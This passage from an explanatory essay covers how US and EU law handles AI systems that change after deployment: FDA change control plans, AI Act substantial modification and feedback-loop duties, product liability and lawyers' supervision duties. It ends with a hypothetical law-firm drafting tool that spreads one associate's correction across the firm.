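Other studies give higher figures. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 more among radiology devices cleared in 2025. Together these make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies must have used different criteria or records. In the radiology study, the FDA's database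 conflicted with the summaries of individual devices in 9 of 34 cases. On any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan.

The public can see only part of these plans. In 74% of them, Dabek and colleagues found a description of how users would learn of changes. Most of those relied on revised labels or instructions, and 18% used release notes. The radiology study found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified how far performance could drift before the manufacturer had to retrain. The full plans may contain more, but manufacturers can keep parts of them confidential.

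A plan also doesn't mean that a device learns while in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a more recent review of AI in gynaecological cancer care, still describes most deployed medical AI as effectively locked. There may be exceptions, so a hospital told that a device learns continuously should ask which authorisation covers this. With Fibresolve, as is usual, the manufacturer retrains the model, tests it and locks it again.

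Language models fit the system less well. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. In August, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* to ask for comments on how to regulate such devices. It describes the document as neither guidance nor a policy proposal. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways such a device could change, including new prompts, a new retrieval method or a new underlying model.

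*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative AI device may change continuously or drift without any separate modification. A tool that stores a note after each correction is an example. The discussion paper suggests repeating benchmark tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. It also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily make that trade, since it has been reluctant to with other devices.

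### What the EU AI Act says about changing systems

European device law has a similar gap. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that change after deployment, and warns that manufacturers may freeze their models as a result. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts the US approach, which leaves these questions to each sector's agency, with the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in many fields.

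Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification." The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

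Suppose a vendor sells courts a tool that finds relevant precedents and updates its ranking every month from judges' corrections. If the vendor described these updates and their limits in its original documentation, the monthly updates need no new assessment. If the vendor then adds a feature that proposes how the judge should decide, the original assessment no longer covers the tool.

This resembles the FDA's approach, except that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device, while the provider of a tool for courts normally carries out the assessment itself. A court that buys such a tool should therefore ask to see which changes the provider planned and how it tested them.

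Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The provider must also address any of these feedback loops that remain. The tool that caused sound claims to fail and then learned from the failures would be a clear example if it were high-risk. The Article doesn't specify a method, so the provider has to choose one, such as including cases that people decided without the tool. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against attempts to manipulate training data.

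Whether these duties apply to a legal tool depends mainly on who it is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, and systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as by an arbitrator. Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, and administrative work such as removing names from judgments is not high-risk. This part of the list does not cover a law firm's ordinary research or drafting tool, even if the firm files the results in court, because the firm uses it for its client and not on the court's behalf. The same product can be high-risk if a vendor offers it to judges for researching cases.

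In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates.

| EU rules | When they apply |
| --- | --- |
| AI Act, makers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses, including assistance to courts | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law | From 2 August 2028 |
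| Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become its provider, but only if the change is significant, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold: fine-tuning that uses about a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The Next Web considers Harvey's Tenet almost certain to fall well below it, which would leave most of the duties for the model with Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. A law firm that trains an adapter on a few thousand edited drafts would use far less computation than Harvey.

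The threshold determines only who is responsible for the general-purpose model. A company that sells a finished product under its own name is the provider of that product even if it stays below the threshold. If it offers the product to courts for legal research, it must meet the high-risk requirements, however little it trained the model.

### Liability for what a product learns

The AI Act sets duties for providers, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation when a defective product harms someone. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, sometimes with the help of legal presumptions, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet.

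Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers can normally defend against a claim by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. For example, a hospital alarm might learn from nurses who dismiss its warnings, then fail to sound during a real emergency in which a patient is injured. A manufacturer that still controlled the software could not escape liability just by showing that the alarm worked on the day of delivery.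 Control includes changes that the manufacturer authorises someone else to make.

A company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. According to the preamble, a product substantially modified by an update or continuous learning counts as newly placed on the market when the modification is made. A tool first sold before December 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after such a modification.

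The directive gives a law firm's clients little protection. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, and the directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes. If a drafting tool learns the wrong notice period and this costs Northgate money, Northgate has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

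Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Claimants will rely on those national laws, which may differ on some points. For example, countries have some freedom to decide whether a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after the deadline, so no court has yet applied them to a product that became defective by learning from its users.

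### Competence and supervision

Lawyers can use an ordinary drafting tool without a regulator's approval, so their professional duties matter more. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their generative AI tools can and cannot do, and to keep that understanding current. How much of the output they have to check depends on the tool and the task.

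In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. This is sensible for software that doesn't change. But if she tested the tool in January and it changed in March, she tested an earlier version. She could repeat the test, or rely on the firm's tests of the March version if they covered the same kind of contract. Otherwise she has to check more of the summaries herself.

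Under the ABA's model rules, partners and managers must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers, and the non-lawyers who assist them, work in line with professional obligations. Opinion 512 applies this to generative AI by calling for clear policies and training. In England and Wales, a solicitor remains accountable for the client work of the people they supervise.

These rules were written for people's work on a client's case, but corrections to a shared tool also need supervision. A junior associate who changes one clause affects one contract, and the partner in charge will probably read it. If the tool turns her change into a lesson for the whole firm, she has in effect revised the firm's guidance, and the partner may never know. A firm's AI policy should therefore cover the review of shared lessons.

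Lawyers who use software are still responsible for checking its output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and they filed invented cases, then stood by them when the court asked questions. The case concerned a lawyer's failure to check citations, not a tool that had learned an error from a colleague.

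### Who answers for a bad correction

Suppose an associate is editing a letter to end one of Northgate's leases and changes the notice period from six months to three. The change is right, because Northgate negotiated a shorter period. But the tool learns it as a general rule and shares it with the whole firm. A colleague then uses the tool to write a similar letter for another client, whose lease requires six months' notice. The letter gives only three, so the notice is invalid and the client loses €400,000.

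The client would normally claim against the firm, which it hired, and possibly against the colleague who sent the letter. A court would probably ask whether a reasonably careful lawyer would have checked the lease, and the answer is likely to be yes, since the correct period is written there. The tool's history would be a weak excuse for not reading the lease. The firm might have a better argument if a careful lawyer could not have found the error, but it would then have to explain why it let one person's correction spread without review.

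The associate's position is less certain. Her correction was right for Northgate, she may not have known that the tool would share it, and she never worked for the client that lost money. Firms are usually liable for their employees' negligence, so the client would have little reason to sue her. No reported case appears to have decided whether a lawyer who corrects a shared tool owes any duty to her colleagues' clients. It would make sense to treat a lawyer who knowingly approves a rule for the whole firm differently from one who was only fixing her own draft.

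The vendor may have contributed most to the error by designing the tool to turn a single edit into a general rule. The firm's claim against the vendor depends largely on their contract. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of €60,000, the firm and its insurer would bear at least €340,000 of the loss, even if a court blamed the vendor for all of it. The vendor might also argue that the firm's lawyer made the edit the tool learned from. It also appears undecided whether a customer's correction reduces a vendor's responsibility for what its software learned. In medicine, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* lists liability among the open questions about AI that changes, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes further uncertainty where software acts without a person involved.

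The contract can settle much of this in advance by making each party responsible for what it controls. The vendor can be responsible for how the tool interprets a correction and how widely the tool applies it, and the firm for the accuracy of the lessons its reviewers approve. Both need the version and lesson logs to show where the three-month rule came from.

A firm can also borrow the FDA's idea of a plan for its contract with a vendor. The contract might, for instance, let the vendor update the tool from the firm's corrections as long as its accuracy on the firm's own test cases stays within one percentage point of that of the version the firm first accepted. The vendor would have to give notice of each update and keep the previous version available for a month. Extending the tool from drafting contracts to advising on tax would need a new agreement, even if the vendor's tests showed it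 did both well.
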